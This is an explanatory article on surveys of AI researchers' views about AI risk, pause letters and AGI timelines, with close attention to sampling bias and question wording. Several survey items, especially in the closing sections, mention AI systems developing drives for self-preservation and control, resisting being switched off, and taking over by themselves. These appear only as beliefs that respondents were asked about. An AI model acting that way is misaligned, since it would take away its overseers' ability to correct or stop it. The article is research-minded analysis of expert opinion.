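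The 87 percent includes people who thought the good and the bad would roughly cancel out, so it is not the share of researchers who expect AI to do more good than harm. A separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which the UCL team cites, shows more clearly how mixed opinions are. The largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits, while only 21 percent were simply positive.

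Researchers and the public agreed more about the harms. When both groups chose from a list of possible negative effects, their top three were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth was a loss of social contact for researchers and worse customer service for the public. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from all over the world, but the UCL team found no substantial differences between researchers working in Britain and the rest.

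The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found a similar pattern in a 2025 report. It surveyed 1,013 "AI experts" living in the United States, drawn from authors and speakers at recent AI conferences. They were more optimistic than the American public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

### What specialists in AI risk say

The Delphi study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists more alarming priorities, partly because it surveyed a different kind of expert. Its respondents came from the AI industry, academia, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). Those named include the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Simon Goldstein and the lawyer Cameron Kerry, none of whom is known for building AI systems. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for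 the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis.

| Survey | Who counted as an expert | Number | When they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Authors at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal | 2,778 | Autumn 2023 |
| UCL | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 4,260 | Summer 2024 |
| Pew | Authors and speakers at AI conferences, living in the United States | 1,013 | Before the 2025 report |
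| Delphi study | Specialists in AI and its risks from several professions | 272 | Late 2025 |

The Delphi experts rated the severity of 24 risks over the following five years on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They rated five risks as the most severe if organisations and governments took no new precautions: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information.

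"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or a system with the wrong goals. MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the study's leaders, gives self-improvement, autonomy and persuasion as examples. On average, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, although the study's threshold for a catastrophe is far below extinction.

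"Competitive dynamics" means the race between AI developers or countries, which could lead them to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical precautions, they put the chance at 10 percent or less, so they evidently thought governments and companies could reduce the risk. Competition was also the most common reason commenters gave for signing Pacing the Frontier, but only 0.2 percent of the answers in the UCL survey mentioned international competition or conflict.

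The two studies differ less than their category names suggest. False information is near the top of both lists. UCL would have counted a respondent's fear that criminals would use AI to attack hospitals under "malicious use", while a Delphi expert with the same fear could have given a high rating to weapons and cyberattacks or to dangerous capabilities. The Delphi study also asked every expert to consider severity, which draws attention to rare and terrible events, while UCL let respondents decide what made a worry important.

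The Delphi experts gave environmental harm more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But only just over 1 percent of the UCL answers mentioned the environment, and about the same share mentioned energy and water use. As with extinction, people may think a disaster is quite possible without naming it as their main worry.

The Delphi percentages are averages of personal beliefs, and the researchers warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below 10 percent. Several rounds of rating helped the experts clear up misunderstandings, but could not correct for a panel of people who already took AI risk seriously enough to specialise in it.

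### How fast did researchers want AI to progress?

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". Grace and colleagues report these answers:

| Preferred speed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
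| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 34.7 percent preferred slower progress and 38.4 percent preferred faster progress. The most common single answer was "somewhat slower", but three times as many people chose "much faster" as "much slower", so campaigners on either side could cite accurate results from this table that seem to support them.

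The condition that all projects would change speed together removes the most common objection to slowing down. Respondents did not have to worry that a cautious company would lose to a careless one, or that the United States would lose to China. Even so, 65 percent of the published researchers surveyed in 2023 preferred the current speed or a faster one. Many supporters of Pacing the Frontier describe the race as a coordination problem. That may be true of the companies, but the researchers also disagreed about whether AI should slow down.

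The 35 percent who wanted slower progress did not necessarily support the pause letter. Respondents were asked what would make them optimistic, and someone can prefer a slower pace without wanting a government to enforce it. The question also covered AI as a whole, while the pause letter was about the few training runs that would produce something stronger than GPT-4. A researcher could have wanted those runs stopped and still hoped for faster progress in medical imaging. When the UCL team asked where governments should change their spending on AI, respondents strongly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about the military.

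The UCL survey also asked whether developers should build AI as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) noted that respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. They were also more likely to name existential risk as their main worry. These findings are compatible because only about 5 percent of the group named existential risk, so those who favoured speed could be almost entirely different people. Some may have thought that delaying an inevitable AGI would only postpone its benefits.

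Few respondents named speed as their main worry. In the open answers, 1.6 percent (about 60 of more than 3,700 people) mentioned how fast AI was developing, and 1 percent (about 40) worried that progress might stall.

### More support for safety research than for a slowdown

Researchers agreed much more about safety research than about how fast AI should advance. Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 researchers how much society should prioritise research that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI, and 70 percent wanted it prioritised more than it was. The question's examples of such research included making models easier to understand and studying policy, so it covered more than preventing extinction. Some respondents saw a version that also mentioned reducing bias, but their answers did not differ significantly from the others'.

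AI Impacts also asked about the alignment problem, as Stuart Russell describes it. Of the respondents, 54 percent thought it was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they generally did not think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems.

A survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found a similar preference for caution. The UCL team reports that 77 percent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Three-quarters also thought that scaling up the AI methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. They had less reason to want a pause, because they did not expect the largest training runs to lead to AGI. Later progress may have changed their minds.

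The pause letter's lesser-known requests, for public funding of safety research and legal liability for harm caused by AI, may therefore have had more support among researchers than the pause itself. Two-thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, although the question did not mention the law. The Delphi experts also assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable.

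### Did researchers change their minds by November 2026?

Sandle reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. His summary doesn't include the survey's sponsor, the number of respondents, how they were recruited or the exact question. Each of these could affect the result, so it is unclear how well the survey represents the field.

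A majority looks like a large shift in opinion from 2023, when 35 percent wanted slower progress. There were reasons for such a shift. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin's September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, described how a series of incidents and warnings had moved self-improving AI to the centre of public debate. Employees of the leading companies had also spoken publicly about the danger, and some of those companies' leaders had called for a slower pace.

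But the questions also seem to have differed. AI Impacts asked about all AI progress, while the new result is about frontier development, which many researchers do not work on and might be happier to see slowed. The new result also combines people who would slow frontier work with those who would stop it, and AI Impacts did not offer stopping as an answer. The answers offered can matter too. If AI Impacts had left out "current speed", and the people who chose it had split evenly between slower and faster, about 48 percent would have preferred slower progress in 2023.

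The meaning of "current speed" has probably changed as well. Employees at the leading companies say that models run experiments and write most of the code, which suggests that work there has sped up. Someone who was content with the pace of 2023 might now think AI moves too fast, without having changed her mind about the ideal pace. If that were true of everyone who chose "current speed" in 2023, they and the people who already wanted slower progress would together make up 62 percent of respondents.

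A majority for slowing down could therefore appear even if opinions had stayed the same, though none of this shows that they did. About a third of published researchers already preferred slower progress in 2023, so unease about the pace of AI was not confined to a small group of safety campaigners then, although Sandle's summary implies that its spread beyond them is recent. To find out how many researchers have changed their minds since, someone would have to put the 2023 question to researchers chosen in the same way, preferably asking about the pace of 2023 as well as the pace of today.

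## How do sampling and wording shape these findings?

Surveys of AI researchers show that many in the field see a real chance of catastrophe, but they can't measure the share who do to within ten percentage points. Open letters can't show the share at all, because nobody counts the people who decline to sign. Small changes to the wording of a question about the future of AI have also moved researchers' combined forecasts by decades.

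### From a researcher to a published figure

The opinion of a researcher who thinks AI is harmless could be missing from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, or from news coverage of it, for several reasons. The survey covered only people who had published in 2022 at one of six venues the team chose. The team found email addresses for 92 percent of them, and about 8 percent of the invitations bounced. The results on catastrophe include only researchers who opened the survey, answered it and reached those questions. Journalists then chose which results to report.

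Each of these steps distorts the result only if it excludes people with certain opinions at a higher rate. Whether a researcher's email address still works probably has little to do with how much they fear AI. The choice of venues could matter more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objects that AI Impacts left out FAccT and AIES, two leading conferences on AI ethics. People who publish there may well worry more about discrimination than about extinction.

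The table follows the people invited to the two largest surveys. The percentages are shares of the invitations in the first row.

| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 (15.0%) | not reported |
| Finished | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Answered the main question on risk | 2,704 (14.6%) | 3,718 (3.7%) |

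The main question in the AI Impacts survey is about five possible outcomes, and some people answered it without finishing the survey. The main question in the UCL survey is about people's greatest worry.

AI Impacts' published response rate of 15 percent includes everyone who answered at least one question. UCL's 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey, and by that measure AI Impacts' rate would have been nearly 18 percent. If both teams had counted only people who answered the main question, UCL's rate would have been 3.7 percent, a quarter of AI Impacts' rate. The gap may be a little smaller, because AI Impacts removed dead addresses from its total and UCL doesn't report doing so.

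### The missing denominator

A list of signatories shows how many people signed a letter but not how many had the chance to, so the list alone cannot show what percentage supported it. The Future of Life Institute personally approached leading researchers weeks before it published the pause letter, and hundreds signed, according to Struckman and Kupiec. If 400 of the researchers approached had signed, that would be 80 percent support among 500 researchers but 8 percent among 5,000.

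The share of readers who sign a letter is harder to estimate once the letter is public, because nobody knows how many people read it without signing. The 31,810 signatures on the pause letter could be 32 percent of 100,000 readers or 0.3 percent of ten million.

Even when we know how many people could have signed a letter, the share who signed gives only the minimum level of support. About one in ten Anthropic employees signed Pacing the Frontier, but support at the company could be far higher.

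Surveys have an advantage over open letters because they also record people who say no. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 researchers in a field sign a letter. Support in the field could be anywhere from 6 to 100 percent. If 150 of them answer a survey instead, and 60 say yes and 90 say no, support could be anywhere from 6 to 91 percent. The maximum is lower because 90 people are known to disagree.

### How far could the missing answers move a result?

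In this example, 150 of 1,000 people responded (15 percent), and 60 of those 150 (40 percent) hold the view. If none of the 850 people who did not respond hold it, the true share is 60 out of 1,000, or 6 percent. If all of them do, it is 910 out of 1,000, or 91 percent. These limits are valid whatever the nonrespondents think, but they assume that the 150 respondents answered honestly.

Of the people the AI Impacts survey reached, 14.6 percent answered the question about long-run outcomes, and 38 percent of those gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Without assumptions about how the others would have answered, the share of all invited researchers who would have said the same could be anywhere between 6 and 91 percent.

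Nobody can do much with a range that wide. Narrowing it takes an assumption about who answers surveys, and the simplest is that people who hold the view respond at *r* times the rate of everyone else. Let *p* be the true share who hold the view and *q* the response rate of those who don't. For each person invited, the survey then collects *prq* answers from holders and (1 − *p*)*q* from the others. The observed share, *s*, is the holders' part of the total:

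*s* = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

The rate *q* cancels out, so the size of the response rate makes no difference here. Only the ratio *r* matters. Solving for the true share gives:

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

If 40 percent of respondents hold a view, and people who hold it are twice as likely to respond as those who don't, the true share is 0.40 / (0.40 + 2 × 0.60), or 25 percent. For example, if 250 of 1,000 researchers hold the view, and 24 percent of them reply along with 12 percent of the other 750, the survey gets 60 answers from the first group and 90 from the second. The view then appears in 60 of 150 answers, or 40 percent.

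| How likely holders are to respond, compared with others | True share if the survey finds 40% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| Three times as likely | 18% |

The survey's answers can't show which row is correct, because they include nothing from people who didn't respond. The 25 percent figure therefore depends on the guess that *r* is 2. But the formula can also show how strong the bias would have to be to overturn a finding.

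Modest differences in response rates could shift the median of 5 percent in either direction. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If these people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up half of all researchers, and any stronger bias would mean the true median was below 5 percent. If people who gave at least 10 percent were instead about 0.6 times as likely to respond as the others, the true median would be 10 percent.

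The broader finding, that a large minority sees a substantial risk, is much more reliable. In the survey, 38 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. If only one in ten researchers actually held that view, they would have to have been 5.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else. That seems unlikely, since the invitation described the survey's topic as the future of AI progress.

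A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem. The usual margin of error on 38 percent of 2,704 answers is less than two percentage points, but it accounts only for chance variation in random sampling. If AI Impacts had collected ten times as many answers with the same *r*, the margin would have shrunk without changing the bias.

### How AI Impacts checked for non-response bias

In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly suggested that researchers who are not concerned about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, provides some evidence that their answers would have differed. It found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A survey that mainly attracted people interested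 in the subject would therefore exaggerate the field's concern.

AI Impacts had tried to avoid this. Besides offering $50 and keeping the invitation vague, the team announced the survey in advance, discussed researchers' concerns with those who wrote back, and sent at least four reminders. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their emails linked to earlier surveys and included some of their names and affiliations, so anyone who looked could have learned that questions about extinction were likely.

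Afterwards the team drew random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, and looked them up in public sources. It compared their gender, region, citations, the year they began a doctorate, and whether they worked in industry or at a university. Some groups were clearly under-represented:

- People in industry were 61 percent as common among those who responded as among those who did not.
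- Women were 66 percent as common.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited.
- People in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

Gaps like these bias a result only if the missing groups would have given different answers. Among those who did respond, answers varied little with employer or citations, which suggests that most of the missing groups would have answered similarly. Women's answers were less extreme, but women were only about one in ten of either sample. Weighting each group properly would therefore change the main results very little.

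This check is useful but can't rule out bias, because researchers' websites don't state how worried they are about AI. Worried professors could have been twice as likely to respond as unworried professors of the same age, sex and country, and the comparison would not have shown it. The gaps by employer and gender do give a sense of scale, since they correspond to values of *r* between roughly 1.5 and 2. If opinion affected response rates as strongly, an observed 40 percent would mean a true share of between 25 and 31 percent.

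Some of the other evidence is reassuring. Few respondents had a particular interest in the topic. On average, 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it, and the lowest rate for any question was 90 percent.

Grace and colleagues also defend their response rate of 15 percent. They cite Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26 percent but an expected rate of only about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. By that standard, their rate is respectable. But a sample with a respectable response rate can still be biased, because the overall rate doesn't appear in the formula.

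A more direct test would be to choose 200 of the researchers who did not respond at random, offer them a larger payment, and keep phoning until most had answered the two or three most important questions. Comparing their answers with those of the original respondents would give an estimate of *r* and cost far less than a new survey.

### Did the questions push people towards alarm?

The critics Scientific American interviewed objected more to the survey's questions than to its response rate. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that somebody would one day build a machine better than people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam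 took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen.

Some researchers also suspected that funding had influenced the questions, because AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which support work on existential risk. Katja Grace replied that she could "probably denounce EA or something", but that she had also written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. She said opinions within AI Impacts were more varied than people think. She did not want extinction to crowd out every other topic, but thought there should be at least one survey about it.

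The funding is a good reason to examine the questions closely. AI Impacts registered its survey and analysis plans in advance and published the full questionnaire and anonymised answers, so readers can test the objections to particular questions against the results.

Dietterich's complaint applies to the question on long-run outcomes, which begins by asking people to assume that such machines will exist. The direct questions about extinction don't ask for this assumption, yet they produced higher averages. The assumption may still have influenced those answers somewhat, since respondents had already answered several other questions about such machines.

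Van Erven's objection does not fit the results well. One version of the extinction question named a cause, humanity's inability to control advanced AI, and people who saw it gave higher probabilities than those who saw the vague version. A detailed scenario with dates and technical steps might have lowered the probabilities, but AI Impacts did not test one.

Mitchell, who ignored her invitation to the survey, guessed that junior people with less email would be more likely to respond. She was right, since highly cited researchers responded less often, but their answers differed too little from other respondents' answers to change the results much.

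Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and the survey's results support him. AI Impacts asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at every task. It gave half of the respondents a probability, such as 50 percent, and asked for a number of years, and it gave the other half a number of years and asked for a probability. The first group's combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 17 years, and the second group's in 34. If the respondents had worked out a firm forecast beforehand, the two methods should have given roughly the same date.

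Changing "tasks" to "occupations" made an even bigger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the second date should not be much later than the first, if at all. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, though the questions before each version also differed.

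Estimates of very small risks may be even less stable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less affected by these differences, but AI Impacts did not show its respondents the odds of rare events.

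This makes 5 percent a rough sign that researchers take the possibility seriously, but too unreliable to use in calculations. Comparisons between years are more reliable because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same. If a question's wording inflated the answers in 2022, it probably inflated them by a similar amount in 2023.

### What happens when an audience selects itself

A lecture at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much answers can differ when respondents choose to attend. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him on stage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event. Kestin and Soares adapted their main question from the AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment.

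About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both before and after the event. Before it, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, and their mean was 50.5 percent. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The audience's median rose to between 60 and 80 percent after the event, but most of the gap between them and the researchers existed before the lecture began.

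Nearly half of the people in the hall completed both surveys, more than three times AI Impacts' response rate. But their answers are a much worse guide to the views of people outside it. Most of the selection happened when people chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, so getting every attendee to answer would not have removed that bias.

Self-selection can't explain the whole difference, and Kestin and Soares list several other causes. Their respondents were mostly not AI researchers. Their question asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably raised the estimates. More than two years of rapid AI progress had also passed since the AI Impacts survey. Their respondents chose from seven ranges, whereas the researchers in the AI Impacts survey typed in a number.

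A researcher who typed 5 percent would have had to choose "5–20%" at Harvard, and Kestin and Soares counted everyone in that range as 12.5 percent. Their method would therefore have raised the researchers' median from 5 to 12.5 percent with no change in their views. A gap of more than 37 points would remain, and the study can't show how much of it each of the other causes explains.

Answers to another question are easier to compare because three surveys used the exact wording of the extinction statement. Before the lecture, 93 percent of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey by Hirabayashi and colleagues, about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did. The wording can't explain these differences, but the dates and the respondents' ages might. Someone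 with a copy of the statement at the lecture hall door could have collected dozens of signatures in a few minutes, and a newspaper could then have accurately reported that dozens of people at a Harvard event had signed it.

### The interviews and the London survey

Participants in the interview study of early signatories passed through more stages of selection than those in either large survey. The Future of Life Institute chose whom to invite to sign, and some of those people signed. The students who ran the study, Struckman and Kupiec, then wrote mainly to signatories with public email addresses, which favours academics, and 37 of the 143 people they contacted contributed. They admit to "unabashed sampling bias" and an exceptionally small sample. They also note that they did not hear from people who favoured caution but disliked the letter's solution.

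Their best-known finding is that only "a few" shared the letter's focus on existential risk. If that means five of the 37, the share among all 143 people they contacted could be anything from 3 to 78 percent. The bias could run in either direction. People who signed despite serious doubts may have welcomed a chance to explain, while those who fully agreed with the letter had less to add. But people who feared extinction may have been especially keen to spread the word. If those who mainly feared extinction were half as likely to respond as other signatories, their true share would be about 24 percent, still a minority.

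The study's evidence is much stronger for showing that a kind of signatory exists. Moshe Vardi told the students that he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter he had signed, and an anonymous signatory had not read all of it. These two cases are enough to prove that a signature doesn't always mean agreement, but they can't show how common such people were among the other signatories. Other writers are also most likely to repeat striking remarks like these.

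UCL found that 3.4 percent of researchers worry most about existential risk. Because of non-response, the true share could easily be double or half that, but it could not plausibly be a majority. Only 3.7 percent of the people invited answered the question, so the true share could in principle be anywhere from about 0.1 to 96 percent. If people with this worry were half as likely to respond as everyone else, it would be about 7 percent. For it to reach 50 percent, everyone else would have to be 28 times as likely to respond as people with this worry.

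O'Donovan and colleagues say that readers can assume "some self-selection bias", since people interested in such questions are unlikely to be typical of the field. Unlike AI Impacts, they do not report comparing respondents with non-respondents. Even so, asking for only one worry limits their finding far more than the sampling does.

### When other people quote the result

Journalists and campaigners can distort a figure even if the survey behind it was sound. The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* reported that 48 percent of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed saw a 5 percent chance of extinction or another extremely bad outcome. The survey found that, among the 68 percent of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48 percent put that chance at 5 percent or more. Among all respondents, the figure was 58 percent. The headline also presented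 the middle of a very wide range of guesses as if scientists had agreed on it.

The title of the Responsible AI UK article about the UCL survey errs in the opposite direction, by suggesting that researchers aren't concerned. In 2023, the AI Impacts team asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55 percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". A sceptic could cite this result to dismiss the fears the survey is famous for, but the question doesn't specify which people or which concerns, and its wording encourages respondents to look for misunderstandings. A researcher could attribute most public concern to misunderstandings and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent.

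Titles also tend to leave out how many people were invited. The title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, for example, includes only the number who answered. The 2023 result can be reported accurately in one sentence: AI Impacts invited 18,459 published researchers, 2,704 answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything, and 38 percent of those gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

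## How do signatories differ from researchers who do not sign?

Nobody appears to have published a study that put the same questions to signatories of an AI safety letter and to similar researchers who did not sign. Separate surveys suggest that the people most worried about AI expect AGI many years sooner than other experts do and consider a catastrophe several times as likely. But the people who did not sign the pause letter include some of the most worried as well as some of the least worried, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts that AI will kill everyone, and Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is close to zero.

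The AI Impacts survey of published researchers can't be used to compare signatories with non-signatories, because the team released the answers anonymously and does not appear to have asked who had signed a letter. Struckman and Kupiec questioned early signatories of the pause letter but not people who had declined to sign it. A future survey could ask researchers whether they had signed, declined or never been asked. Those who declined would be the most useful comparison group, since a researcher who never heard of a letter did not decide against signing it.

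### The most worried experts and the others

Leaders of the AI safety field are the best available proxy for signatories, although nobody has published how many of them signed. In a February 2026 survey, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent and their mean was 34 percent. The lowest estimate was 5 percent, which was the median among the published researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

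That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The summit question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war and other disasters, and the surveys were more than two years apart, during which AI progressed rapidly. The organisers had also invited people who work on existential risk, so a low median would have been very surprising. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10 percent, and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility but not necessarily a bad outcome.

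These respondents worried about people misusing AI as well as about AI taking over by itself. When the survey asked which problems deserved more effort, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they leaned slightly towards putting less effort into the risk of AI taking over by itself. They may have been judging which problem was more neglected rather than which frightened them more.

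The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel with a wider range of opinion. *Introducing LEAP* describes how the institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. The experts include industry leaders, policy researchers and economists as well as AI scientists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047. The people surveyed before the summit gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2033.

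The gap is probably wider than 17 years, because the 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive this century. With an 80 percent chance that it does, the overall chance reaches 50 percent when the chance assuming arrival this century reaches 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). On that assumption, the median expert gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, so 62.5 percent falls in about 2057. This puts the two groups about 24 years apart, though the estimate is rough because it combines the medians of different questions.

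Different definitions of AGI could widen or narrow the gap. The summit survey defined it as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual jobs, better and more cheaply than people. Several respondents said they gave later dates because of the need for robots. The panel's definition excluded physical work, but required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every other occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The panel was also forecasting when most of its own members would agree that AGI existed, which might take a while.

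In May and June the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI in 2030 was still only a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if by then it could match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. This threshold is much lower than extinction, but the question left out futures in which people survive without any power.

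The summit respondents' dates for AGI fit the rapid scenario better than the slow one, so their 25 percent risk estimate is more fairly compared with the 10 percent for that scenario than with the 2 percent for the slow one. On that comparison, much of the disagreement about danger comes from different expectations of how soon powerful AI will exist. Among the summit respondents, those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected timing account for about 6 percent of the variation in their risk estimates.

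The table brings together the nearest available evidence on four questions.

| Question | Signatories, or the closest group | Other researchers and experts | How comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main worries | Nearly all early signatories interviewed by Struckman and Kupiec in 2023 feared models that nobody understands; "a few" mainly feared existential risk | Misuse and false information led the 2024 UCL survey; 3.4% named existential risk | Poorly: signatories could name many worries, researchers only one |
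| Probability of catastrophe | Safety leaders, 2026: median 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | AI Impacts, 2023: median 5% within 100 years, from AI. Forecasting Research Institute, 2026: 2% to 10% for mass death from AI by 2100 | Poorly: the questions cover different events and causes |
| Timing of AGI | Safety leaders, 2026: even odds by 2033 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026: 2050, if it arrives this century. AI Impacts, 2023: 2047 for every task | Fairly well for the two 2026 surveys, apart from the definitions |
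| Wish to slow down | All early signatories interviewed in 2023 | 35% of published researchers in 2023 | Very poorly: the signatories had already signed a request for a pause |

### Tools and agents

Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 people, about 10 percent of the 1,090 Field emailed. Those emailed were mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, but they also included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in ERA:AI, an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. The fellowship funded the survey, and Field was a fellow there at the time. Field calls all the respondents experts, but one published paper or a year of experience in machine learning was enough to qualify.

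About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship. These percentages fit 86 respondents better than 111, probably because some people dropped out before the end. The safety researchers' average scores are all consistent with a group of seven, so one person could shift them noticeably.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows six of them.

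| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
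| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

People who thought future AIs would be tools were more likely to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would always work. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool", and people who held it generally wanted AGI sooner. People with the opposite outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", believed that advanced AI will try to preserve itself and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

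The correlations would look much the same whether experts fell into two camps or held a continuous range of views, and Field does not report how many people held each outlook. Of the respondents, 77 percent thought that researchers should be concerned and 43 percent thought that the risks were overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can find the headlines exaggerated and still want engineers to take precautions.

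Field also asked how well respondents knew some basic ideas in AI safety. Nearly half (47 percent) knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Only 23 percent knew scalable oversight that well, which is the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 21 percent had the same familiarity with instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The survey's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who "had heard of" this theory, but 37 percent knew at least a little about it and others had heard the name.

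### Does ignorance explain low concern?

Field suspects that experts who doubt the danger often don't know the arguments, and the survey gives this some support. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the respondents who know the safety literature best include those who chose to join a safety fellowship, and they were probably worried before they applied.

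Judging by the published percentages, about 20 people knew scalable oversight well, and three of them trusted the off switch. None of the seven safety researchers can have trusted it, because their average was 1.3. If all seven were among the 20, three of the other 13 trusted it, or 23 percent. That would still be below 41 percent, but the comparison would be based on only 13 people. Across the whole survey, familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated.

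People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43 percent of respondents knew at most the name of "empirical risk minimisation", although almost everyone who trains a model does it. The term means adjusting a model until it makes as few errors as possible on its training data. 51 percent of respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, more than twice the share who knew instrumental convergence well.

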